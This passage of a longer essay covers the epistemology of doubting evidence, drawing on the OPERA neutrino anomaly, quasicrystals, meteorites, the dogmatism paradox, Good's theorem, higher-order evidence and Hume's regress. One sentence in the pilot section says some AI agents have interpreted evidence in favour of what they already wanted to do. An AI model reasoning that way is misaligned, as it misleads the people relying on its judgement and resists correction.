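In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust, from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA* (2011) gives the excess speed as 7.4 kilometres per second and offers a speculative theory to explain it. OPERA offered no such theory and asked other physicists to examine the result.

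The team put the random error at about 7 nanoseconds and the error from known limitations of the equipment at about 7 more. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 10 nanoseconds. The arrival was early by six times that, and random errors would produce a deviation of six standard deviations only about twice in a billion tries. But this figure covers only the errors the team had thought of, not a common fault in the clock.

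Physicists had strong reasons to suspect a fault in OPERA's measurement. Relativity had by then passed a century of tests in which particles never exceeded the speed of light. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. If they had been faster than light by the same proportion as OPERA's, about 1 part in 40,000, they would have arrived about four years early. This did not quite rule out OPERA's result, because the star's neutrinos had far less energy and a neutrino's speed might depend on its energy.

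OPERA could not tell when each neutrino had left CERN, because the proton pulses that produced the neutrinos each lasted about 10,000 nanoseconds. The team instead compared the shape of the pulses with the pattern of more than 15,000 arrivals. *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011) questioned this step. CERN then sent pulses only a few nanoseconds long, so that each neutrino's departure time was known, and twenty neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This showed that the statistical method had not caused the early result, but the new test used the same clock and so could not rule out a clock error.

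In February 2012 OPERA reported a loose connection in the optical fibre that carried the time signal to the detector's clock. Too little light was getting through, so the signal registered about 70 nanoseconds late and the clock recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, in the clock's rate, had partly hidden the first. Cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector confirmed this explanation, because the two detectors' times had diverged in 2008 and agreed again when the team fixed the connection at the end of 2011.

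The following month, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that neutrinos from the same beam had not arrived early at another detector at Gran Sasso. OPERA repeated its measurement (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*). The final version of its original paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2011), gives an arrival time compatible with the speed of light.

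A physicist who simply called the faster-than-light neutrino result impossible in September 2011 would have been right, but would not have found the loose optical fibre. The people who had made the measurement found it.

### Shechtman's forbidden crystal

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, a materials scientist working at the United States National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same after a tenth of a turn. Sharp spots indicate an orderly arrangement of atoms, but crystallographers believed no orderly arrangement could have this symmetry.

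Crystallographers had a proof that a regularly repeating pattern cannot look the same after a fifth or a tenth of a turn. Suppose a flat pattern of points repeats regularly in two directions. Any rotation that leaves the pattern unchanged must carry each point onto a point in the pattern, which implies that twice the cosine of the angle is a whole number. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the only possible rotations, apart from a full turn, are a half, a third, a quarter and a sixth of a turn. Twice the cosine is about 0.62 for a fifth of a turn and about 1.62 for a tenth. The same restriction holds for repeating patterns in three dimensions.

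The proof is correct, but it applies only to atoms arranged in a repeating pattern. The belief that all crystals repeat was a generalisation from experience. Shechtman told the magazine of SKF, an engineering company, that it rested on a vast number of studies rather than on theory. The atoms in his alloy were arranged in an orderly pattern that never repeated, and such materials are now called quasicrystals.

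Crystallographers also had a specific alternative explanation, called twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at different angles. Their combined pattern can imitate a forbidden symmetry. Academia Europaea's *Dan Shechtman* describes how Shechtman tested for this by making a series of images, each using the electrons from only part of the pattern. If the sample had been made of twins, different pieces of it should have lit up in different images, but he found no sign of this. Others had seen such materials before him but had labelled them as twins or unidentified substances.

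Shechtman clearly faced hostility, but he had more support than the popular story suggests. Frontline's *The crystal gazer* reports that he could convince no one for almost two and a half years and that his superior asked him to leave the research group for bringing disgrace on it, though Shechtman himself told Nordic Life Science (*Dan Shechtman*) that the unpleasant period lasted about a year and a half. Hargittai's *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery* points out that colleagues at the Bureau helped with the experiments and that three scientists, including John Cahn, a leading figure in the field, joined Shechtman as co-authors of the November 1984 paper. NIST, as the Bureau is now called, credits Cahn's public support with making crystallographers take notice at once.

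Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, held out much longer. He said there were no quasicrystals, only quasi-scientists, and argued that the pattern came from twinned cubic crystals with very large repeating units. This hypothesis was respectable in 1985 but became less so as other laboratories made quasicrystals from many different alloys, some stable enough to grow into pieces that could be studied with X-rays. Frontline writes that Pauling finally conceded, but other accounts describe him as an opponent until he died in 1994. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal so that it no longer excluded Shechtman's alloy, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Adversity, quasicrystals and a Nobel*. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

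### Stones from the sky

Country people had reported falling stones for centuries, but most eighteenth-century scholars did not believe them. Some of these scholars had examined the evidence. Lavoisier and two colleagues analysed a stone that witnesses had seen fall at Lucé in France in 1768, and decided that it was an ordinary stone struck by lightning. This was plausible, because lightning does melt the surface of rocks. They also shared the view of many scholars that space beyond the Moon contained no small bodies, which ruled out the reports.

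In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued that the stones came from space and were connected with fireballs. He relied on written reports. Smithsonian Magazine, drawing on the meteorite researcher Matthieu Gounelle, notes that Chladni weakened his case by never visiting the site of a fall to question witnesses.

So many people, including English visitors, saw stones fall near Siena in June 1794 that the event was hard to deny. But Vesuvius had erupted the day before, so a scholar could accept the fall and attribute the stones to the volcano. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard found that stones from falls in different countries resembled one another and contained nickel, which is unusual in ordinary rock.

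On 26 April 1803, about 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, according to the introduction to Biot's *The Meteorite Report*. The French interior minister sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot set out on 26 June and questioned travellers on the road before he reached the town (Espace pour la vie, 2023). *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (Cambridge University Press, 2021) explains that he first examined the local minerals and man-made objects to see whether the stones could have come from the area. He then took statements from witnesses, including coachmen, clergymen and professional people.

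Biot found that the stones differed from the local rock in composition and structure, a comparison that the American Astronomical Society (2018) treats as the final piece of evidence. He also mapped where they had landed. If the stones had not fallen from the sky, people with different occupations in different villages would have had to invent the same noises and the same shower of stones, and somebody would have had to scatter thousands of unfamiliar rocks over the countryside to match their accounts. Biot presented his report in Paris on 18 July.

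Scientists came to accept that meteorites were extraterrestrial more gradually than Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* claims. It says that hardly anyone believed this before the L'Aigle fall and nearly everyone did afterwards. Meteorite Times' *Siena, Wold Cottage, L’Aigle, Soldani, Chladni, Baptiste-Biot, King and Howard contributed to* cites the historian Ursula Marvin, who traces the modern study of meteorites to the Siena fall, nine years before L'Aigle. Biot's inquiry at L'Aigle showed that stones had fallen but did not settle where they came from. Some scientists, including Biot, thought that volcanoes on the Moon might have thrown them out.

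### Good and bad reasons for doubt

The amount of evidence for a theory does not determine whether its defenders are right to doubt a measurement. Crystallographers had studied repeating crystals for seventy years when they wrongly doubted Shechtman's discovery, whereas relativity was only two years old when Einstein rightly defended it. But the crystallographers' evidence was weaker than it looked, because researchers who found exceptions had classified them as twinned crystals and so removed counterexamples to the rule. Scholars who dismissed reports of falling stones protected their belief about empty space in the same way, and software that flagged low Antarctic ozone readings as probable errors in the 1980s could have hidden counterexamples too. The muon's lifetime was better support for Feynman and Gell-Mann's theory, because nobody had used the theory to decide which muons to count.

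Naming a specific fault does not make a doubter right either. Planck named the electric field, Pauling named twinning and Lavoisier named lightning. A named fault is useful because someone can check for it, but the doubter then has to accept the result. When short pulses showed that OPERA's statistics were not the problem, physicists moved on to the clock. Pauling kept proposing new arrangements of twins, even though Shechtman had tested for twins before publishing. The Copernicans who distrusted the telescope's star discs happened to be right, although for a long time they could not name a fault.

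Einstein, Gell-Mann and the OPERA team all said which further observations would count as evidence, and waited for them. Waiting helps only if the new observation can avoid the suspected fault, which the neighbouring detector could do but OPERA's own repetition in 2011 could not. Bucherer's result carried extra weight because it contradicted his own theory, and Pauling could have given the same weight to results from the laboratories that made quasicrystals after 1984.

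### Why famous cases give no success rate

The doubters were right in three of these five disputes, but that does not mean a scientist who distrusts a measurement has a 60% chance of being right. People remember these disputes because of how they ended. If scientists distrusted 1,000 measurements, historians could write about three successes and two failures whether the scientists had been right about 900 of them or only 100.

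The selection of cases could distort the record in either direction. Most measurement faults, such as a dirty electrical contact, are too mundane for historians to write about, so the record omits many correct doubts. It also omits mistaken doubts that nobody ever discovered. We know that some researchers dismissed quasicrystals as twinned crystals only because Shechtman did not, and other discoveries may still be recorded in notebooks as experimental error.

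Hindsight also makes the successful doubters look more reasonable than they were. If later experiments had confirmed Kaufmann's measurements, historians could have cited Einstein's same 1907 review as an example of a theorist clinging to his theory, and praised Lorentz for his honesty. To find out how often doubters are right, someone would have to list disputed measurements before anyone knew the answers, for instance by recording every unexpected result in one laboratory over ten years, including those explained within an afternoon.

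## May an agent that is sure of its conclusion ignore evidence against it?

In 1958 Feynman and Gell-Mann trusted their theory enough to reject the helium experiment, but Gell-Mann still proposed a new test that the theory might have failed. In a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that someone who knows something can ignore all later evidence against it. The conclusion looks absurd, even though each step of the argument looks correct.

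### The dogmatism paradox

Gilbert Harman put Kripke's argument into print in 1973. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, break it into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A person knows that a claim is true.
2. She also knows that if the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because it supports something false.
3. She can therefore deduce, and so come to know, that any evidence against the claim is misleading.
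4. She comes across some evidence against the claim and deduces that it is misleading.
5. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading, so she may disregard it.

The third and fourth steps rely on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing and correctly deduces a second from it also knows the second. Closure is hard to give up, because people learn a great deal by deduction.

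The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates the argument with an example from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. A woman knows her car is in the car park. Her reliable colleague Doug tells her he saw a truck tow away a car just like hers. She reasons that her car is in the car park, so Doug's report must be misleading. She can dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the sight of the empty space, in the same way.

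The argument is about knowledge, and nobody can know something false. But people who are sure of a falsehood usually think they know it, so they can reason the same way. Pauling presumably thought he knew that Shechtman's alloy consisted of ordinary crystals. If knowledge gave people permission to ignore evidence, everyone who felt sure would claim that permission.

Harman answers that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Before Doug speaks, the woman knows that her car is there, so she knows that any evidence against this would be misleading. But, as Harman put it, "getting that further evidence can change what I know". Once Doug has spoken, she has good reason to doubt that the car is there. If she no longer knows that it is there, she no longer knows that his report is misleading.

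Suppose she is 99% sure that the car is there. If it were gone, Doug would report a tow 90% of the time. If it were there, he would report one 1% of the time, because he might have seen a similar car. In 10,000 cases, the car is there in 9,900, and Doug wrongly reports a tow in 99 of them. The car is gone in the other 100, and he correctly reports a tow in 90 of them. Before he speaks, she can be more than 99% confident that he will not correctly report a tow. After he reports one, the probability that he is wrong is only 99/189, or about 52%.

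Sorensen developed Harman's answer by explaining what is odd about the statement "If Doug reports a tow, he is wrong". Someone may know this beforehand but cannot use it, because learning that Doug has reported a tow gives them a reason to abandon the statement. Sorensen called this junk knowledge. Sharon and Spectre compare it to a man's claim that if Mary comes to the party, he will dance in the street with his underwear on his head. He is confident of this only because he is confident that Mary will not come, so if she does come, his friends should not expect him to dance.

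### What Harman's answer leaves unexplained

Sharon and Spectre think that Sorensen's example is too easy, because the woman is bound to know about Doug's report once he has made it. They discuss John Hawthorne's case of a football fan who correctly believes a report in *The Times* that Manchester United won. *The Guardian* has printed the wrong result, but he doesn't know that. Closure implies he knows that either *The Guardian* also reported a win or it made a mistake. But people are reluctant to say he knows this, since he has never opened *The Guardian*. Sharon and Spectre complain that on Harman's account "knowledge isn't vulnerable until it is", and they consider the paradox a serious challenge to closure.

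*Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow, 2024) discusses the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's objection that Harman's answer works only when the new evidence is strong enough to destroy a person's knowledge of a claim. If the evidence is weaker, the person still knows the claim and can still deduce that the evidence is misleading. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that philosophers must either accept some dogmatism or deny that people may always disregard evidence they know to be misleading.

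The second option is better. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a coin has two heads, and that otherwise it is fair. Ten heads in a row raise that chance to about one in a thousand, so she is still 99.9% sure that the coin is fair, and most people would say that she still knows it. But she should keep the evidence, just as the bridge inspector should keep her scanner's first report, because another ten heads would raise the chance to about 50%. She must keep even misleading evidence, because she cannot distinguish it from the first of a series of results that will prove her wrong.

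Discarding weak evidence can also make an agent more confident than it should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rachel Fraser applies this point to Millikan's measurements of the electron's charge. If an experimenter removes the values that lie far from the expected one, the remaining values will agree closely whatever the true value is, because he selected them for agreement. He may then mistake their agreement for evidence that he was right to remove the others.

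Kripke raised a further problem. Harman explains why the woman should listen to Doug once he has spoken, but not why she should let him speak. As long as she knows that her car is there, she knows that Doug could only mislead her, so she might avoid him. Salow imagines someone taking a pill that stops her from ever changing her mind.

In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor (2019) compares a resolution to ignore evidence with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A rich man offers a million dollars to anyone who intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make them ill for a day. He pays for the intention, whether or not they drink. By tomorrow the money will be won or lost, so nobody will have a reason to drink, and anyone who sees this in advance cannot rationally intend to. Likewise, someone who foresees that it will be irrational to ignore the evidence when it arrives cannot rationally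 resolve to ignore it. The comparison works well for resolutions, but it is less clear that it works for the pill, which an agent can take now without planning to do anything irrational later.

Salow answers both. He begins with people who are sure of a claim and sure that no strong evidence against it will turn up. The reader of *The Times* expects *The Guardian* to print the same result, so he has no reason to avoid reading it. But people are sometimes sure of a claim while admitting that strong evidence against it might turn up. In Salow's example, a traveller lifts a suitcase and judges that it weighs between 12 and 18 kilograms. If he learned that it weighed more than 17.5, he would no longer be sure that it weighed less than 18. He might reason that finding out could only make him lose a true belief, and so refuse to weigh the suitcase.

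That reasoning fails because he assumes the belief would still be true in the situation where he lost it. If the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kilograms, his estimate was badly off, and the suitcase could easily weigh more than 18 too. Salow concludes that people should stay open to evidence because, if strong evidence against their view turned up, there would be a good chance they were wrong.

### Good's theorem

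Salow's solution avoids probabilities, but he thinks the same idea lies behind a theorem the British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that, on certain assumptions, an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it acts. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to two earlier sources, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

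The proof compares two agents, one that picks a single act now and one that looks first and then picks the best act for whatever result it gets:

**value of looking first = the sum, over all possible results, of P(result) × value of the best act given that result**

An agent that looks at the evidence can still act as it would have without looking, so looking cannot make it do worse on average. If at least one possible result would make a different act better, the agent does better on average by looking.

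Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a pump is sound. Starting it is worth 10 if she is right and costs 50 if she is wrong, and leaving it off is worth 0. If she starts it at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. She could first run a free test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the pump is sound or faulty. For 100 such pumps, the results would be:

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
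|---|---|---|
| Sound pump | 81 | 9 |
| Faulty pump | 1 | 9 |

If she starts only the 82 pumps that pass, she gains 81 × 10 and loses 50, for a net gain of 760, or 7.6 per pump across all 100. A pump that fails is only 50% likely to be sound, so starting it would have an expected value of −20, and she should leave it off.

The dogmatist overestimates how likely a failed test is to mislead her. She argues that it probably would because the pump is probably sound, but a sound pump is much less likely to fail the test than a faulty one. Out of 100 pumps, the test misleads her about nine sound ones, which costs her 90, but stops her from starting nine faulty ones, which saves her 450. The difference is 360, which is the gain of 3.6 per pump.

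If she had been 99% sure of the pump, she would have had no practical reason to run this one test. A failure would leave her about 92% sure, and starting the pump would still have an expected value of 5. With these payoffs, one failure would not change the decision of anyone who starts out more than about 97.8% sure. But a second failure, on a test with independent errors, would leave her only 55% sure, and starting the pump would then be a mistake.

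Good's theorem gives an agent that is completely certain of its conclusion no reason to seek evidence. Under the theorem, the agent calculates the value of evidence from its own probabilities, and an agent that gives its conclusion a probability of 1 does not expect any result to change what it should do. It would therefore value every test at zero, even if it were wrong.

### When an agent may refuse to look

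*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) calls the theorem's conclusion, as people usually state it, "clearly false". The theorem depends on several assumptions. One is that looking doesn't change anything else that matters, but a photographer who opens an old camera to check for film may ruin the pictures. Good also assumed that the agent learns the evidence for certain, though *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence.

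The most common exception is evidence that takes money or effort to get. The engineer who is 90% sure should pay at most 3.6 for the test. Cremonini could have defended his refusal to look through Galileo's telescope again in this way, but only if the effort of another look outweighed what he was likely to learn. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls volitionists, hold that judging a claim to be true includes resolving to stop inquiring into it. That resolution can be sensible when more evidence would be hard to get. It is a much weaker reason for discarding evidence that has already arrived, because the agent has already spent most of the money or effort it required.

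An agent may also lack exact probabilities. Suppose a man can bet on a fair coin, winning 10 on heads and losing 5 on tails. The bet is worth 2.5, so he means to take it. He knows so little about some other claim that he will say only that its probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether the claim is true offers to tell him whether "The coin landed heads" and the claim match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, heads becomes exactly as probable as the claim. If they don't, heads becomes as probable as the claim's being false. Either way, the probability of heads widens from one half to anywhere between 0 and 1, which statisticians call dilation. If he judges bets by the worst case, he will now turn the bet down whichever answer he gets. He can foresee this, so by his own standards he is better off not asking.

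Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory on which rational people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a gamble, they start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting it. A cautious person might square the chance, so that 90% counts as 81%.

Suppose a cautious engineer of this kind is 90% sure that a pump is sound, and starting a faulty one loses her only 5. Starting it at once is worth −5 + 0.9² × 15, or 7.15. If the pump failed the free test, starting it would be worth −5 + 0.5² × 15, or −1.25, so she would leave it off. Running the test gives her a 99% chance of not starting a faulty pump and an 81% chance of starting a sound one, which beforehand is worth −5 + 0.99² × 5 + 0.81² × 10, or about 6.46. She therefore prefers not to run the test, although it is free,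 because she expects a failed test would make her too cautious by her present standards. Buchak accepts that people can rationally avoid free evidence in such cases, but critics count this against her theory.

Finally, an agent may expect to handle the evidence badly. The engineer who is 99% sure might know that she panics and leaves a pump off whenever it fails a test. With the original loss of 50 for starting a faulty pump, starting the pump untested has an expected value of 9.4. Testing it first has an expected value of only 8.86, because she will leave too many sound pumps off. Salow notes that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic when someone does not expect to respond to it rationally. But an agent that wants to keep its belief could easily make this excuse, so it needs evidence of earlier mistakes, such as a record of sound pumps that it left off.

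### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the engineer's 90% or 99% has been a given, but an agent may have got such a number from a faulty argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion has found its probability if the argument is sound. The overall probability also depends on what happens if it is not:

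**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

Here X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose one in a thousand such arguments fails, and X has a probability of 1% if this one does. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the expert's figure. In a more cautious example, Ord and colleagues give X a probability of one in a thousand if the argument fails, and still get a total of just over one in a million.

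The formula matters just as much when someone reports that a supposedly impossible thing has happened. Suppose two independent witnesses report X. Each would always report X if it happened, and would report it one time in a thousand if it didn't. An agent whose prior for X was one in a billion would now give X a probability of about 0.1% and dismiss both witnesses. An agent whose prior was one in 100,000 would give X about 91%, and would be about as sure that its argument against X had failed, since X would be almost impossible if the argument were sound.

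One failure in a thousand is, if anything, an optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though the calculations are simple and patients' lives may depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

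An argument can also fail even when its calculations are correct. Ord and colleagues distinguish an argument's calculations from its model of the particular case and from the general theory behind that model. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Many geologists thought the rocks must have taken longer to form, but Kelvin's calculation seemed more rigorous. The physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. The crystallographers who doubted Shechtman applied a valid proof about repeating patterns to atoms that did not form one.

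A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. In 1999 physicists estimated a risk below 2 in a billion per year that a new accelerator at Brookhaven, in the United States, would create a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw five years after the accelerator started running. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to consider the question if it had not. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk became even smaller.

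The hardest number to find is the probability of X if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea of it. A reasonable starting point is the probability the agent would have given X if it had never heard the argument. A single argument should therefore not change the agent's probability for X by a factor of billions. Several independent arguments can justify a larger change than one can, because all of them would have to fail. For example, in 2008 two physicists argued that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless because they would decay at once. They added that even black holes that did not decay should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced ones that the Earth could capture, and the Earth has survived. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter or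 they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

An agent can also learn something that makes it doubt its own reasoning on a particular occasion. In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies describes a pilot flying alone over Arizona who wonders whether she has enough fuel for a detour via the Grand Canyon. She knows how much fuel she has, how far it will take her and how far she has to go. She does the sum correctly and concludes that she has enough.

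Now suppose she learns that the cabin may be short of oxygen. A pilot may not notice the shortage even as it impairs her judgement, according to *Hypoxia*, an article by AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* quotes a version of the case by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which pilots in this condition reach the correct conclusion only half the time. The oxygen warning is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether the pilot's reasoning is reliable rather than about the fuel.

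Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts the pilot's oxygen warning with an updated weather forecast. The forecast may require him to become less confident of sun tomorrow, but only the warning suggests that the earlier reasoning was bad. Christensen holds that the pilot should become less confident even if her sum was correct. She cannot answer that she has checked the sum, because checking it relies on the ability that is in doubt. She has to set the calculation aside and ask how often pilots in her condition get such sums right.

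If the answer is half the time, she should be about 50% confident. If 100 pilots with this degree of oxygen shortage all conclude that they have enough fuel and trust their sums, about 50 will set out without enough. If they all turn back instead, about 50 will miss the Grand Canyon even though they had enough fuel. All 100 could say, with equal confidence, that their sums are right.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a lack of oxygen in the cabin does not use fuel. The pilot's figures for fuel and distance logically imply that she has enough fuel, whether or not she can breathe properly. If she applies Bayes' rule to those figures, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her confidence that she has enough.

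In 2015 Michael Titelbaum argued that someone who has reasoned correctly may stand by the result despite evidence against it, because no evidence can make it rational to be wrong about what rationality requires. He relied on the principle that nobody can rationally hold a belief while believing that it is irrational. Suppose that the pilot's figures require her to believe that she has enough fuel, and that the warning makes it rational for her to think this belief is irrational. She would then be rational in holding both beliefs, which the principle forbids. But a defender of Christensen can accept the principle and conclude instead that once the warning arrives, the figures no longer require the pilot to believe that she has enough fuel.

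Lasonen-Aarnio takes a less stark position. She argues that a pilot who did the sum correctly may keep her knowledge if she sticks to her answer, but can still deserve criticism. Ignoring warnings about her own reasoning is a bad habit, because it will lead her to keep a wrong answer when she makes a mistake. This explains much of why the pilot seems reckless without implying that a correct proof stops supporting its conclusion. But it does not help her decide what to do, since she cannot use the sum itself to find out whether she did it correctly.

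Much of this dispute is about what to call the pilot's belief. Titelbaum is right that the figures still imply there is enough fuel, and a computer on the ground with the same figures should ignore her oxygen supply. But the pilot has to act on her own reading of the figures, which she should trust only as much as a gauge that is right half the time. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* raises the same difficulty about a detective who reached his belief by a reliable process but has evidence that the process is unreliable. He too can act only on what he has reason to think about the process.

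Repeating the sum will not help the pilot much, because a shortage of oxygen could make her repeat the same mistake or overlook it. She would do better to breathe from an oxygen bottle first, or to radio her figures to someone on the ground. If a controller who gets such sums right 99% of the time also says that she has enough fuel, she can be about 99% confident again. Some AI agents have interpreted evidence in favour of what they already wanted to do. An agent that may be doing this also needs a check by someone who does not share the bias.

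### Hume's checks on checks

The controller could also make a mistake, and so could anyone who checks the controller. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume observed that even a mathematician is not fully confident of a new proof until he has gone over it several times and his friends have approved it. He must therefore judge how reliable his reasoning is. But the same fallible mind makes that judgement, so he must judge the reliability of that judgement too, and so on. Hume thought that each new doubt took away a little more of the original confidence and that, because the series never ends, eventually none would be left.

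If every check removed 1% of the remaining confidence, 69 checks would reduce it from 100% to about 50%, and further checks would bring it towards zero. Hume thought people would still go on believing things, because the mind soon finds such reasoning too strained to follow.

A doubt about an estimate can raise it as well as lower it, but Hume treated every doubt as though it could only count against the conclusion. Suppose the mathematician thinks that proofs like his are correct 90% of the time, then realises that the true figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. His confidence in the proof should still be 90%, the average of the two. Hume's mistake is the same as leaving out the second term in the formula of Ord and colleagues, which covers the chance that a belief is true even if a check on it was faulty.

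Even doubts that can only lower confidence need not reduce it to zero. If the first doubt removes 1%, the next 0.1%, the next 0.01% and so on, confidence that starts at 100% never falls below 98.8%. Doubts can shrink like this when each check is done by a different person or with a different method, but the pilot's would not if she did all the checking in the same thin air.

Ord and colleagues faced a small version of the regress, since their own argument about flawed arguments might be flawed. They supposed, very pessimistically, that there was a 90% chance that people should simply accept experts' figures. In one example, their argument had raised a risk from one in a billion to about one in a million. The new estimate was 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still about a hundred times the expert's figure. They concede that no argument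 can fully allow for its own failure, because that always takes a further argument. In practice, an agent can stop checking when another check would take more effort than it is likely to be worth, just as the engineer can stop testing her pump.

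## Can an argument show that observation as a whole is untrustworthy?

The pilot who was short of oxygen had reason to distrust her sums, but not her fuel gauge. By contrast, the Eleatics, a group of Greek philosophers in the fifth century BC, trusted their reasoning so completely that they denied all change and motion, despite what they saw. This comes close to global scepticism, the view that no observation gives knowledge or justified belief about the world.

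Aristotle summarises the Eleatics' reasoning in *On Generation and Corruption*. They argued that a void would be nothing, and so does not exist. Without a void, things have no empty place to move into, so nothing moves. Nor can there be more than one thing, since only empty space could keep two things apart. The Eleatics also considered whether the world might consist of many pieces in contact. If it could be divided everywhere, no undivided piece would be left. If it could be divided only in some places, they saw no reason why it should be those places. They concluded that the universe is one and motionless, and disregarded the senses because "one ought to follow the argument".

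Aristotle admitted that these opinions seem to follow logically in a debate, but he thought believing them was "next door to madness". No lunatic, he wrote, is so far out of his senses as to think that fire and ice are one. He didn't identify the faulty step here, but there are several candidates. The first atomists, Leucippus and Democritus, agreed that motion requires a void, but since things obviously move, they concluded that the void exists. One can also deny that motion requires a void, because a fish can swim through water that closes up behind it.

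### The self-defeat argument

Democritus doubted the senses, holding that colour and sweetness exist only by convention and that in reality there are only atoms and void. But in a fragment preserved by the physician Galen, he has the senses reply to the mind, "you get your evidence from us and then you overthrow us?" They warn that this overthrow will be the mind's downfall (translation from *Democritus and the Poetics of (N)othing*). Some ancient readers concluded that Democritus thought knowledge was impossible. Lee argues in *Democritus on knowledge and the senses* that Democritus thought knowledge requires both the senses and the mind.

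The senses' complaint can be stated as an argument about anyone who tries to discredit observation:

1. She argues that observation never gives anyone a reason to believe anything about the world.
2. At least one of her premises is a claim about the world that only observation supports.
3. If her conclusion is true, she has no reason to believe that premise.
4. So if her conclusion is true, her argument gives her no reason to believe it.

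The senses might still be unreliable, even though her argument cannot show it. She could also say that she is only borrowing the premise from people who trust observation, to show that their beliefs conflict. That is a fair way to argue, and it forces them to give up a belief. But as Duhem pointed out about physics, they can choose which one, and they may trust some other assumption much less than observation as a whole.

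People can learn from observation that their senses sometimes, or even often, mislead them, but each discovery of this kind relies on other observations. For example, someone who sees a straight stick look bent in water knows that it is straight only because she has felt it or looked at it out of the water. If she concluded from the illusion that nobody should trust their eyes, her argument would still depend on those observations.

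The self-defeat argument does not apply to reasoning whose premises need no support from observation. The Eleatics would have said that their premises needed none. But logic alone can do little to discredit the senses, because reliable and unreliable senses are both logically possible. A logician would have to show that what people observe is self-contradictory, as the Eleatics tried to do with motion. Even then, anyone who works through a long proof has to rely on memory or sight for the earlier steps.

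### Dreams and demons

René Descartes raised more durable doubts in his *Meditations* (1641), because his arguments need only the possibility of error. In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), a paper by Wright and Davies, the philosopher Crispin Wright reconstructs the argument from dreaming roughly as follows:

1. Whether someone is dreaming is a question of fact, so to have grounds for thinking she is awake, she must carry out some test.
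2. The result of a test is no better supported than her independent grounds for thinking that she carried it out properly. A measurement of a desk, for instance, is only as good as her grounds for trusting the tape measure and how she used it.
3. To trust a test of whether she is awake, she therefore needs independent grounds for thinking that she did not dream the test.
4. So she needs grounds for thinking she is awake before she can get any.
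5. Without such grounds, she has none for anything that her present experience seems to show.

Descartes also imagined a powerful demon that gives people false experiences. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, states the usual modern version:

1. Nobody is in a position to know that a demon is not deceiving them.
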